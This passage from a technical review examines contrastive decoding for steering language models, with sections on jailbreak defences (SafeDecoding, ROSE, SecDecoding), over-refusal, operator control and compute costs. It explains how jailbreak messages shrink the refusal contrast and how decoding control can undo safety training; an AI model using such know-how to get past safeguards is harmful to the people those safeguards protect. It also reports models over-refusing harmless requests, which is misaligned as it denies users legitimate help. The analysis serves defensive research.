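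The best stopping point varied widely even within a task. On three kinds of task, choosing it for each prompt raised success rates by 9.5 to 13.4 points over the best single stopping point. A developer who sets one strength or schedule from an average score will therefore steer many prompts badly. These figures come from a model that can fill in any part of the text first, so the timing may not carry over to models that write from left to right.

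### Controls for steered text

Together, these studies suggest five checks for any claim that a contrast enforces a behaviour.

| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The method helped only by making sampling less random |
| The mask without the contrast | The mask produced the gain |
| A constant shift for all prompts | The contrast only made one kind of answer more common |
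| Random noise of the same size | Any disturbance of the logits would have helped |
| Results for each prompt | The average hides prompts that got worse |

In their tests on system prompts, Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding (temperature 0), so their improvements over the unsteered model can't come from less random sampling. A mask can't explain the improvements either, because their formula doesn't include one and a mask alone never changes the top choice. But Dong and colleagues didn't test a constant shift or matched noise, or report how many individual prompts got worse.

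For refusals, a constant shift would add a fixed amount to the logits of openings such as "Sorry", whatever the question. This could plausibly reproduce the results with the default negative prompt, which made models refuse legitimate questions as well as off-topic ones. It does not explain the results with the explicit negative prompt well, because three of the five models then accepted more legitimate questions and refused more ordinary off-topic ones. A constant shift towards refusing would have made them accept fewer legitimate questions, so the contrast must have carried some information about the question in those models.

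Sham prompts are roughly equivalent to matched noise. In the tests of self-debiasing on GPT-2, a prefix of random letters gave about half of the full reduction in toxicity. In *Less is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Their usual negative prompt is "OUTPUT ERROR", but meaningless prompts such as "apple" also improved accuracy over no guidance, though by less, and so did positive prompts such as "OUTPUT CORRECT". They have no explanation for this. Part of the gain seems to come from the meaning of the negative prompt, and the rest from disturbing the input.

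### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a contrast can help or do damage at many more points. Yang and colleagues tested five of them at α = 0.5 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy over eight sampled runs. The last column shows results when guidance is applied only where the entropy of the next-token distribution is above 1.

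| Model | No guidance | Guidance at every token | Guidance at uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.2% | 48.3% | 62.9% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 60.0% | 65.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 73.3% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3% | 75.4% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.6% | 72.9% | 82.9% |

Guiding every token lowered accuracy in four of the five models, while guiding only the uncertain ones raised it in all five. The size of the gains is less certain. At a stricter threshold, the method guided only about one token in 10,000 in Ling-mini-2.0, yet the score was 5 points higher than without guidance. Guiding so few tokens probably can't explain a 5-point difference, so chance may account for part of the other gains too.

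Greedy decoding can be a poor baseline for reasoning models. On difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1-7B often got stuck repeating itself under greedy decoding and scored 29.3%, compared with 51.5% with selective guidance. Much of that gain may come from breaking the repetition, which ordinary sampling could also do. A fair test therefore needs to use the model's recommended sampling settings as well as greedy decoding.

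In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) also steered only at uncertain tokens. Their negative input replaces the reasoning tokens the model was most confident about with meaningless placeholders. The method raised accuracy on competition maths by roughly 3 to 5 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6, in Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They say the subtraction works by making the model more confident at uncertain points. Lowering the temperature at those points would also do that, so the comparison doesn't show that the choice of negative input mattered.

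The best evidence that a contrast can carry the intended signal comes from an attempt to shorten reasoning. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) steered Qwen3-32B with a model about a fiftieth of its size. The small model reads the reasoning so far under two prompts, one telling it to go straight to the answer and the other to double-check every step. The method multiplies the difference between the small model's two sets of logits by α = 5 and adds the result to the large model's logits. A mask keeps only the large model's most likely tokens, enough to cover 95% of its probability.

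Across 528 problems in maths, science and programming, this shortened the reasoning by 31%, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points from 70.8%, a difference Luo and Chen treat as no change. In correct solutions, 65% to 89% of the tokens saved came after the right answer first appeared, where further checking was most likely to be redundant. Reversing the sign of α made the reasoning longer. Luo and Chen also ran a control with random targets and concluded that the shortening depends on which tokens the small model makes less likely.

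One of their baselines works much like a constant shift. It bans 17 words that often begin another check, such as "wait", wherever they occur. The ban shortened reasoning by 20% but reduced accuracy by 2.7 points overall and by 14.4 points on the 2025 AIME problems, where the contrast did not reduce accuracy. Unlike a fixed penalty, the contrast could allow "wait" in the middle of a calculation and discourage another check once the model had an answer.

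In two other model families, the contrast also shortened reasoning more than a prompt asking for brevity did. On two sets of maths problems, it cut the length by 25% for EXAONE-4.0 and 40% for Granite-4.2, while the prompt cut it by 8% and 14%. But length is easy to measure, and a small model can judge it without solving the problem. These results don't show that a contrast would be as selective for the harmfulness of a request or the truth of an answer.

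### Agents and long conversations

Luo and Chen also tested a coding agent, which writes a program, runs tests on it and gets one chance to repair it. The contrast cut the agent's reasoning by 20% per turn and raised the share of programs that passed from 88.4% to 90.4%. A simpler rule that stops the reasoning early cut it by 41% and raised the pass rate by 4.5 points. Without either method, the agent used its whole allowance on reasoning in 16% to 20% of turns and wrote no program. Much of the improvement may therefore come from leaving room to write a program.

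This agent takes at most two turns, so it is far simpler than agents that use tools for hours. Dong and colleagues also tested only single exchanges, with one system prompt and one user message. In a long conversation, both inputs contain all the earlier replies. If those replies follow the system prompt, the model will tend to continue in the same way even under the negative prompt, which shrinks the difference that α multiplies. If the replies have drifted away from the system prompt, both inputs will contain many examples of the wrong behaviour, which the contrast will have to overcome. Results from single exchanges therefore can't show how strongly a given α would enforce an instruction in a long conversation.

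## Refusals, over-refusal and hostile users

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get past this training with a jailbreak, a message written to make the model comply. Several contrastive methods are meant to restore the refusal while the model writes. Some steer mainly the first few words, which usually determine whether the model refuses.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found that safety training changes a model's predictions mostly at the start of a reply and leaves later positions almost unchanged. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, tested the effect of a reply's opening by giving three models 100 jailbreak prompts collected from real users. The prompts worked on Qwen2-7B 85% of the time, but only 19% of the time when the team forced its replies to begin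 with "I'm".

### A safety-tuned copy for the first two tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, noticed that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely first word, words that open refusals stay among the top candidates. To promote them, they trained an expert copy of the model. The original model answered 36 harmful requests, GPT-4 kept only the answers that were refusals, and the copy trained on those. The two models' predictions are then combined as probabilities, not logits:

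score = original probability + α × (expert probability − original probability)

The decoder considers only tokens that both models rank highly. It uses α = 3 for the first two tokens of the reply and then returns to normal decoding.

Suppose a jailbreak leads the original model to give "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.02, while the expert gives them 0.55 and 0.30. With α = 3, "Sure" scores 0.90 − 3 × 0.35 = −0.15 and "Sorry" scores 0.02 + 3 × 0.28 = 0.86, so the model refuses even though the expert alone would have complied. At this α, "Sorry" scores higher whenever the expert's gap between the two words is less than two-thirds of the original model's gap.

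Xu and colleagues tested five open models with about 7 billion parameters against six kinds of jailbreak. On Vicuna-7B, which had weak safety training, the attacks succeeded 40% to 100% of the time without the defence and at most 9% with it. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the defence reduced the highest success rate from 32% to 4%. It also lowered scores on MT-Bench, which rates replies to ordinary requests out of 10, from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama-2.

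In 31 of 250 replies, the model refused at first and then complied. Xu and colleagues call such cases rare, but that is about one in eight, and steering only two tokens does nothing to prevent them. Xu and colleagues also count an attack as failed if the reply contains a refusal phrase anywhere, so their success rates can leave out these replies. GPT-4's harm ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, also support the main result. Vicuna's average ratings under attack fell from 3.6–4.9 to 1.1–1.4.

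### Subtracting a harmful prompt

ROSE needs no second model. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, contrast an ordinary safety prompt with a "reverse" prompt, which describes a dishonest assistant that must obey every command and ignore moral and legal limits:

steered logits = logits with the safety prompt − 0.5 × logits with the reverse prompt

Under greedy decoding, this is equivalent to α = 1. On DangerousQA, a set of 200 harmful questions, ChatGPT judged 76.5% of Alpaca-7B's replies harmless with ROSE, compared with 69% with the safety prompt alone and 25% with no system prompt. Most of the improvement came from the prompt, and the contrast added 7.5 points. For Alpaca-13B, the contrast added 13.5 points, raising the share of harmless replies from 71.5% to 85%.

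The wording of the reverse prompt mattered less than one might expect from its purpose. On CValues, a multiple-choice test of responsible answers in Chinese, ROSE raised Alpaca-7B's accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. Replacing the reverse prompt with a nonsense prompt about a pineapple-scented juggler still produced about four fifths of that gain. On SafetyBench, another test, the reverse prompt added about one point and the nonsense prompt gave no benefit.

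Zhong and colleagues found no loss on general tests. Alpaca-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, stayed at about 48%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares replies to everyday instructions, rose from 37% to 43%. But neither test measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest contains 250 such requests and 200 unsafe ones, but the team reported results only for the unsafe ones.

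Adversarial Contrastive Decoding replaces both written prompts with learned ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, start from a safety prompt and its opposite, convert them into the vectors that the model uses to represent words, and adjust the vectors directly. The results, called soft prompts, need not correspond to any text. The training data consists of 600 replies to 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. For the safeguarding prompt, training minimises the sum of three average losses:

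- −log P(token), over refusals of harmful requests
- −log(1 − P(token)), over replies that comply with harmful requests
- −log P(token), over replies to harmless requests

The first two terms encourage refusal, and the third discourages the model from refusing everything. The adversarial prompt swaps the roles of refusing and complying but keeps the third term. The decoder then uses ROSE's formula with the same strength.

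The team tested seven models on 100 harmful requests from each of five collections. On average, 71.4% of replies were harmless with a written safety prompt, 84.4% after subtracting the model's predictions under a written opposite prompt, and 92.4% with the two soft prompts. Subtracting the model's predictions with no system prompt gave 85.4%, so the written opposite prompt had no advantage over an empty one, unlike in the ROSE tests.

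On plain requests without jailbreaks, the gains were largest in models with little safety training. The share of harmless replies rose from 50% to 92% for an uncensored Llama-2-7B and from 92% to 97% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama-2-7B-chat had almost no room to improve because at least 98% of its replies were already harmless.

The contrast needed a safety prompt to work. When Zhang and colleagues left it out and subtracted only the uncensored Llama-2's predictions under the adversarial prompt, just 15% to 19% of replies were harmless. Neither input made refusals likely, so the contrast had little to amplify.

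The team checked three models on general tasks, using 100 questions from each of two tests. Two models kept their scores or improved slightly. Guanaco-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%, and its share of truthful answers fell from 47% to 45%. Like the tests used for ROSE, these don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Borrowing the signal from small models

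Training a safety expert for a very large model is expensive, so a smaller expert would be convenient. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) tried the simplest version, using a 1.1-billion-parameter expert in SafeDecoding's formula for a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. It reports that a high strength made the model less useful and a low one didn't make it safe enough, probably because the difference between a small expert and a large original contains the small model's lack of ability as well as its caution.

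SecDecoding avoids this by taking both sides of the difference from small models, as proxy-tuning does:

steered logits = large model + α × (small safety-tuned model − small original model)

The strength changes at every token:

α = 10 × (1 − e^(−10d)) × e^(−0.05(t − 1))

Here t is the token's position in the reply, and d is the total difference between the probabilities that the two small models give to words associated with refusals. At the first token, α is about 9.9 if the models differ strongly (d = 0.5), about 0.95 if d is 0.01, and about 0.1 if d is 0.001. The last factor weakens the steering as the reply continues, to 39% of its initial strength by the 20th token.

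The tests used 50 harmful requests and seven kinds of attack. The table gives the average success rates. "Uncensored" models are public versions that other people had altered to remove their safety training.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama-3-70B, uncensored | 90% | 71% | 12% |

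SafeDecoding did much worse on the two largest models than its paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues also found it weak on uncensored models, and argue that an expert trained from an unsafe model isn't safe enough to provide a strong contrast. The success rates in the table again depend on refusal phrases, so a reply that refuses and then complies could be counted as a refusal.

SecDecoding preserved more of the models' usefulness than SafeDecoding did. On Just-Eval, which scores replies from 1 to 5, Qwen2-7B averaged 4.34 without a defence, 4.32 with SecDecoding and 3.92 with SafeDecoding. For the uncensored Llama-3-8B, the averages were 4.36, 4.20 and 2.74. SecDecoding also lowered the Llama model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 51.9 to 43.2, although Wang and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't compromise usefulness.

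The small pair can also weaken the large model's refusals. When the small models came from a different family than the large one, they sometimes gave more probability to a different opening for a refusal. The contrast could then lower the probability of the large model's own refusal below that of an unsafe reply. Wang and colleagues describe this as uncommon.

### Why one direction can't fix both faults

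Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, give the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a question about a video game. Qwen3-8B refused, and its most likely first token was "I", with a probability of 60.8%. "Kill" and "Sure", which would have started an answer, had probabilities of 0.87% and 0.41%. An over-cautious model still has answers among its candidates, much like the refusals that remain among a jailbroken model's.

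Contrastive decoding can make a model refuse more or less often, but pushing every request the same way makes the model either refuse more harmless requests or answer more harmful ones. Qi and colleagues measured this by extracting a refusal signal from each model and either always adding it or always subtracting it. Their method, AdaCD, adds or subtracts the signal depending on the request. The table gives average refusal rates for Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

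| Decoding | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Always add the refusal signal | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always subtract it | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| AdaCD | 19.2% | 99.5% |

Always adding the signal made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests, with very little gain in safety. Always subtracting it halved over-refusal, but the share of harmful requests that got past the model rose from about 0.5% to 2.5%. Dong and colleagues' tests on off-topic questions showed a similar trade-off.

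To extract the refusal signal, AdaCD runs the model with and without the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!", subtracts the second set of logits from the first, and turns the result into probabilities with the softmax function. For the first few tokens of a reply, it scores each plausible token as follows:

score = probability with the refusal prompt ± 4.5 × refusal signal

AdaCD adds the signal only if the request passes two tests, and otherwise subtracts it. First, the model's most likely token must be the same with and without the refusal prompt. Second, that token's probability without the prompt must be at least 0.9 times its probability with it.

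In the Call of Duty example, the model favours "I" without the refusal prompt, so the request could pass the first test. But if the refusal prompt raised the probability of "I" to 95%, for instance, the second test would require at least 85.5% without that prompt. The actual probability is 60.8%, so AdaCD would subtract the signal, making an answer more likely. For a plainly harmful request, the model would almost certainly refuse with or without the refusal prompt, so AdaCD would add the signal.

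AdaCD reduced over-refusal by 10.4 percentage points on average and left the refusal of harmful requests almost unchanged. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 0.13 points for the latter, but its results table gives 0.07. On the hardest of the three sets of harmless requests, Llama-3 still refused 31%, down from 67%, and Gemma-2 still refused 63%, down from 79%.

The harmful requests in these tests were plain ones, which the models already refused. AdaCD decides whether to add or subtract the refusal signal by checking whether the unprompted model is about to refuse, and a successful jailbreak stops it from refusing. If the model were about to begin with "Sure", the two top tokens would differ, and the rule would subtract the refusal signal even though the request was harmful. Qi and colleagues report no test of this case, so their results support AdaCD as a remedy for over-refusal but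 not as a defence against jailbreaks.

Retraining involves a similar trade-off. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that reducing over-refusal usually makes a model worse at rejecting harmful requests. They propose further training to help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The user's message is in both inputs

The operator controls the system prompts and the models, but the user's message appears on both sides of the contrast. A hostile message can therefore change the difference that the method relies on. Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and a method like ROSE contrasts a safety prompt with a reverse prompt:

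| Message | "Sorry" with the safety prompt | "Sorry" with the reverse prompt | "Sorry" after steering, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Same request in a jailbreak | 4% | 2% | 8% |

The jailbreak makes the model likely to comply under either prompt, so a refusal starts out less probable and the contrast between the prompts is smaller. Raising the chance of refusal to 50% would now require α ≈ 4.5, which could badly damage replies to other users. A plausibility mask at τ = 0.1 would exclude the refusal whatever the value of α.

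A message can also distort the contrast without shrinking it. If the message makes the model more likely to refuse under the reverse prompt than under the safety prompt, the subtraction will favour compliance. Self-debiasing has a similar problem in chat models, which may refuse a prompt for bad behaviour instead of following it.

Using separate models doesn't remove the weakness, because they read the message too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SecDecoding may fail if its small models don't recognise subtle hostile intent. Its varying strength, α, makes such a failure worse. If a message reduces d from 0.5 to 0.01, α falls by about 90%, and the difference it multiplies also shrinks.

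Wang and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning raised the probability of refusal words even when the fine-tuned model still complied. Contrastive decoding could amplify that increase into a refusal, which helps explain the low attack success rates in their tests.

Those rates apply to known attacks, and none of these evaluations reports an attacker who adapted to the defence. Zhong and colleagues placed one widely used jailbreak prompt before each question. In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, an earlier version of the work on soft prompts, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried two fixed jailbreak prompts on Mistral-7B. Their method raised the share of harmless replies from 21% to 75% against one prompt and from 44% to 96% against the other.

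SafeDecoding and SecDecoding were tested against a wider range of attacks, including some that search automatically for effective wording, but those searches targeted the unprotected model rather than the defended one. Xu and colleagues expect attackers to find ways around their method, and suggest randomising α and the number of steered tokens to make this harder. A 1% success rate on a fixed set of prompts therefore doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed if they knew about the defence and could keep trying.

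### Who runs the decoding

Safety training is stored in a model's weights, but a contrast exists only in the software that generates the text. With a hosted model, the provider runs that software, so users can't remove the second input or set α to zero. The provider can also change the prompts or the strength for everyone as soon as it discovers a new attack.

Whoever runs a model with downloadable weights chooses how to decode. A company can add a contrast to its own copy to protect its customers, but the original developer can't make anyone else do so. Published work has shown that someone who controls the decoding can also use the same arithmetic to counteract a model's safety training. Safety training at least remains in place by default when a model is downloaded, although it can be removed too, as the uncensored models in the SecDecoding tests show.

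An operator can also weaken refusals by accident. Many systems save time with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Some versions save more time by checking less strictly. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) found that this looser checking had little effect on general benchmarks but could do much more harm to security-critical behaviour. It proposes checking the early tokens of a reply more strictly than later ones. Operators should therefore test a contrast together with every shortcut the live system uses.

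Many companies build products on a model that another company hosts. They control the system prompt but not the decoding, so they can add a contrast only if the provider returns probabilities for the relevant tokens. In the Call of Duty example, "Sure" ranked fifth, so a service that returned only the top four tokens would have left it out. The service must also let the customer continue a partial reply, because each steered token becomes part of the input for the next one.

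Wang and colleagues combined SecDecoding with GPT-3.5, for which OpenAI returned the five most likely tokens. They report that the success rates of five attacks fell to 0–1%. But nearly all the figures in their GPT-3.5 table, including every figure for the undefended model, are identical to those for Qwen2-7B. This suggests a copying error, so the result isn't reliable evidence that the method works through a restricted service.

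Providers decide how many token probabilities to return, which models return them, and whether customers can continue a partial reply. They can change these terms at any time, so a company that depends on a hosted model should check all three in the current documentation before planning to use contrastive decoding. If its model doesn't offer both the token probabilities the method needs and the ability to continue a partial reply, only the provider can apply the method in full.

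## Compute cost and results compared with fine-tuning

For a company that controls its own decoding, contrastive decoding adds a cost to every reply, while fine-tuning is mostly a one-time cost. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how many replies the company generates. How well each method works depends on the behaviour the company wants.

### What each design adds per token

A language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. This rule leaves out attention to earlier text, which matters mainly in very long conversations. The compute needed for contrastive decoding is therefore roughly proportional to the number of parameters used, summed over all its passes. The table applies this rule to methods described earlier.

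| Design | Example | Arithmetic per token, compared with the base model alone |
|---|---|---|
| CFG and other contrasts between two prompts | Any model | 2 times |
| Self-debiasing against six faults | GPT-2 XL, seven passes | 7 times |
| DExperts, large pair | Three models the size of GPT-2 Large | 3 times |
| DExperts, small pair | GPT-2 Large and two copies of the smallest GPT-2 | 1.3 times |
| Proxy-tuning | Llama-2-13B and two 7B models | 2.1 times |
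| Proxy-tuning | Llama-2-70B and two 7B models | 1.2 times |
| Large model against a small one | OPT-13B and OPT-125M | 1.01 times |
| DoubtLess | Qwen3-32B and a small model under two prompts | 1.04 times |

Running three models can take less compute than running one model twice, as long as two of the three are small. DoubtLess adds about 4% to the compute per token but shortens the reasoning by 31%, so total compute falls by more than a quarter.

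CFG needs only one copy of the weights, while proxy-tuning Llama-2-70B uses three models, which raises the memory for the weights from 140 to about 168 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But CFG needs a second key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 megabytes per token. At 1,000 tokens it takes 0.13 gigabytes, which is small next to 16 gigabytes of weights. At 100,000 tokens it takes 13 gigabytes, and a second cache nearly as large could halve the number of long conversations that fit on a server.

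How much contrastive decoding increases waiting time depends on how busy the server is. To produce one token, a chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. On an Nvidia H100, this takes about 5 milliseconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, while the arithmetic takes less than 0.02 milliseconds. If the software processes both inputs in one batch, it reads the weights once for both, so a single user would hardly notice the second input. A server already handling hundreds of conversations has no spare computing capacity, so each second input takes the place of another user. When contrastive decoding uses two different models, batching can't avoid the extra reading, because each model has its own weights. An operator can run the models at the same time on separate chips, but has to pay for those chips.

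### Reading the prompt twice

The model also has to read the second input before it begins the reply. Servers often store the key-value cache of a system prompt and reuse it for every user, and they can do this for both the positive and the negative prompt. They can't share the cache of the user's message between the two inputs, because the model's intermediate results for each token depend on everything before it.

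The table shows how many tokens the model processes when the system prompt has 2,000 tokens, the user's message 200 and the reply 300, with a negative prompt of either 10 or 2,000 tokens.

| | No contrast | Short negative prompt | Long negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored in advance | 2,500 | 3,010 | 5,000 |
| Both system prompts stored | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A contrast with a short negative prompt adds only 20% to the total compute when prompts aren't cached, but doubles it when they are. The number of extra tokens is almost the same in both cases. Caching lowers the total, but it saves little of the compute used by the contrast itself unless the negative prompt is long. The model would have to process a long document in the user's message twice, except in methods like context-aware decoding, where the negative input leaves the document out.

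### A break-even with fine-tuning

Training costs about six operations per parameter for each training token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens, the total is 6 × P × D. A second pass costs 2 × P for each token it processes, so the two costs are equal after

6 × P × D / (2 × P) = 3 × D tokens

The point at which CFG has used more compute than fine-tuning does not depend on the size of the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10^18 operations, and CFG exceeds that after its second input has processed 300 million tokens. At 1,000 of these tokens per reply, counting both reading and writing, this happens after 300,000 replies. A service that sends 10,000 replies a day would reach that number in a month, while one that sends 100 a day would need more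 than eight years.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, often less than 1% of the total. Training still runs forward and backward through the frozen weights but skips calculating how to change them. This reduces training to about four operations per parameter and lowers the break-even point to 200,000 replies. LoRA reduces memory use much more than computation. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model typically needs about 128 gigabytes for the weights and the values used to update them, while LoRA needs little more than the 16 gigabytes of weights, plus working space. An operator can merge the added weights into the model, which then needs the same compute to run as the original, or keep a separate small set for each behaviour.

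Proxy-tuning a very large model moves the threshold the other way. For Llama-2-70B with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, direct fine-tuning takes ten times as much compute as tuning the small model, while running the pair adds a fifth to the compute for each generated token. Proxy-tuning therefore uses less total compute until the model has generated 13.5 tokens for every training token, or 1.35 million replies in the same example. The proxy-tuned model would still be less capable on some tasks than a directly tuned one, as the maths results showed.

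Computing is often the smallest expense in fine-tuning. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would do the 4.8 × 10^18 operations in about 3.4 hours, which costs $10 at a rental price of $3 an hour. If collecting and checking the training data costs $5,000, the break-even rises from 300,000 replies to about 150 million. Generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does, and if that makes each operation ten times as expensive, the break-even falls to 15 million. Fine-tuning therefore becomes worthwhile at far fewer replies for a developer who already has good data than for one who would have to create it. Both methods also need testing, and contrastive decoding needs extra tests to choose the negative prompt and the strength of the contrast.

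### A direct comparison on Llama 3.1 8B

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared CFG and fine-tuning on the same model and tests. The goal was to make models follow guardrails, which the paper defines as system prompt instructions that a reply clearly either obeys or breaks. "Answer only in English" is a guardrail, but "be funny" is not. Real system prompts from two public collections contained 5.1 guardrails on average.

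They used five tests:

- **Distractors:** 504 conversations that include 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to draw the model away from its role.
- **Handwritten cases:** 239 requests that either fit the system prompt or conflict with it. About half of the cases add a list of banned words.
- **Prompt-injection game:** The model must say "Access Granted" only to users who give the right code, and must not reveal the code. The attacks come from human players.
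- **Rules:** Security tasks and children's games in which users try to get the model to break a rule.
- **Formatting:** The checkable IFEval constraints, moved into the system prompt.

For CFG, the team left the system prompt out of the negative input. On the rules test, they also tried leaving out only the rules. They used a plausibility mask with τ = 0.1 and tested ten strengths from α = 0.1 to α = 1.

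The fine-tuning had two stages. The first used about 151,000 conversations. The team created 18,497 of these from real system prompts, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the user messages and GPT-4o writing the replies. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on about 30,000 pairs of replies, which makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. In a third of the pairs, the worse reply came from Mistral 7B, which often ignored the system prompt.

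The table gives the percentage of cases passed. The CFG columns use the best strength for each test, and the last column is calculated from the first three.

| Test | Plain model | Plain model with CFG | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model with CFG | Share of the fine-tuning gain from CFG alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | 63.3 | 78.8 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 86% |
| Formatting | 66.6 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 61% |
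| Handwritten cases | 51.9 | 57.7 | 66.5 | 68.2 | 40% |
| Prompt-injection game | 55.4 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 25% |
| Rules | 62.3 | 64.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 7% |

Fine-tuning beat CFG on every test, by margins ranging from 2.5 points on distractors to 21.3 on rules. CFG did best when the model had lost track of instructions that no one was disputing, and worst when users tried to override the system prompt. Mu and colleagues suggest that CFG amplifies the model's existing mechanism for obeying system prompts. On this view, the plain model had too little of that mechanism to resist a determined user, and fine-tuning had to create it.

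The distractor result is also relevant to long conversations. In half of the distractor cases, the examples are spread over several turns, and both of CFG's inputs contain all of them. The contrast could still bring the model back to its role in many cases. However, the examples were planted and came from another task, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model's own earlier replies have drifted.

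Choosing the best strength on the test itself favours CFG, but this explains only a small part of its gains. With the same mid-range strength of α = 0.5 on every test, the average gain is 6.4 points instead of 7.8. For the fine-tuned model, the average gain from CFG falls from 1.7 points to 0.6, which hardly justifies twice the arithmetic. The smaller gains are also uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals for the plain model with and without CFG overlap on rules and handwritten cases.

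The comparison also favours fine-tuning because much of the training data targeted skills that the tests measure. The data included attempted prompt injections, instructions with checkable constraints, and system prompts from the same public collections as the test prompts. However, the team kept the 14 test prompts themselves out of the training data.

Fine-tuning could also make a model much worse on some tests. In a separate set of runs, the first stage alone cut the distractor score from 61.9% to 29.2%, perhaps because few of its examples contained long conversations. DPO alone raised that score to 83.3% but lowered the prompt-injection score from 55.5% to 46.9%. Only the two stages together did well on every test. CFG scored higher than the first stage alone on three of the five tests.

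Mu and colleagues also tried using the extra compute to have the model check its own reply and correct any breach of the system prompt. This raised the plain model's scores by 4 to 8 points on three tests and lowered them by about 4 points on the other two, the prompt-injection game and the rules test. CFG scored higher than this method on all five.

If every example and every reply in a pair had 1,000 tokens, and the team used each once, the whole training programme would take roughly as much compute as contrastive decoding's second pass for 700,000 replies of 1,000 tokens. This estimate counts about eight operations per parameter per token for DPO, which also runs the original model on both replies.

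### Whether guidance matches a model twice the size

CFG doubles the arithmetic, so an alternative use of the same compute is a model with twice as many parameters. Sanchez and colleagues claimed in 2023 that CFG improves a model as much as doubling its size does. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, LLaMA-7B with CFG scored higher than PaLM-540B, a Google model with 77 times as many parameters.

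Their broader analysis used nine standard tests to compare guided models with unguided models of twice the size, at equal compute. The base models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. There was no significant difference on five tests, and each group did better on two of the other four.

This evidence is weaker than the claim implies. A test can miss a real difference if it includes too few models. Sanchez and colleagues also used a strict threshold for significance, and two of the five apparent ties had p-values of 0.012 and 0.030. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only three of the nine results would be ties. The analysis also used the best guidance scale for each guided result.

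If the claim holds, CFG's advantage is that it uses less memory. An 8-billion-parameter model with guidance does as much arithmetic per token as a 16-billion-parameter model, but stores half as many weights. The second key-value cache cancels some of this saving in long conversations. All the models in the analysis date from 2023 or earlier and had little or no training to follow instructions, so a developer choosing between current models would have to repeat the comparison.

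### Getting the speed back with a small model

When the negative distribution comes from a small model, that model can also draft tokens for speculative decoding, which speeds up the large model. *Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used the same small model for both purposes.

In the experiments, Llama-2-7B drafted four tokens at a time and Llama-2-70B processed all four at once. The software combined the two models' predictions into the contrastive distribution. It accepted a drafted token if this distribution gave the token at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it accepted the token with a probability equal to the contrastive probability divided by the small model's. After a rejection, it drew a replacement from the tokens to which the contrastive distribution gave a higher probability than the small model did. The output follows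 exactly the same distribution as ordinary contrastive decoding, which is slower.

The expected speed-up over using the large model alone is

(1 − r^(k+1)) / [(1 − r) × (1 + c × k + c × r^k)]

Here k is the number of drafted tokens, r is the chance that the software accepts each one, and c is the time for a small pass divided by the time for a large one. The numerator divided by (1 − r) is the average number of tokens gained per round. The last bracket is the time for one round, which includes one large pass, k small passes, and one more small pass if the software accepts the whole draft.

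| Chance of accepting a token | Time for a small pass, relative to a large one | Speed-up with four drafted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 times (slower) |

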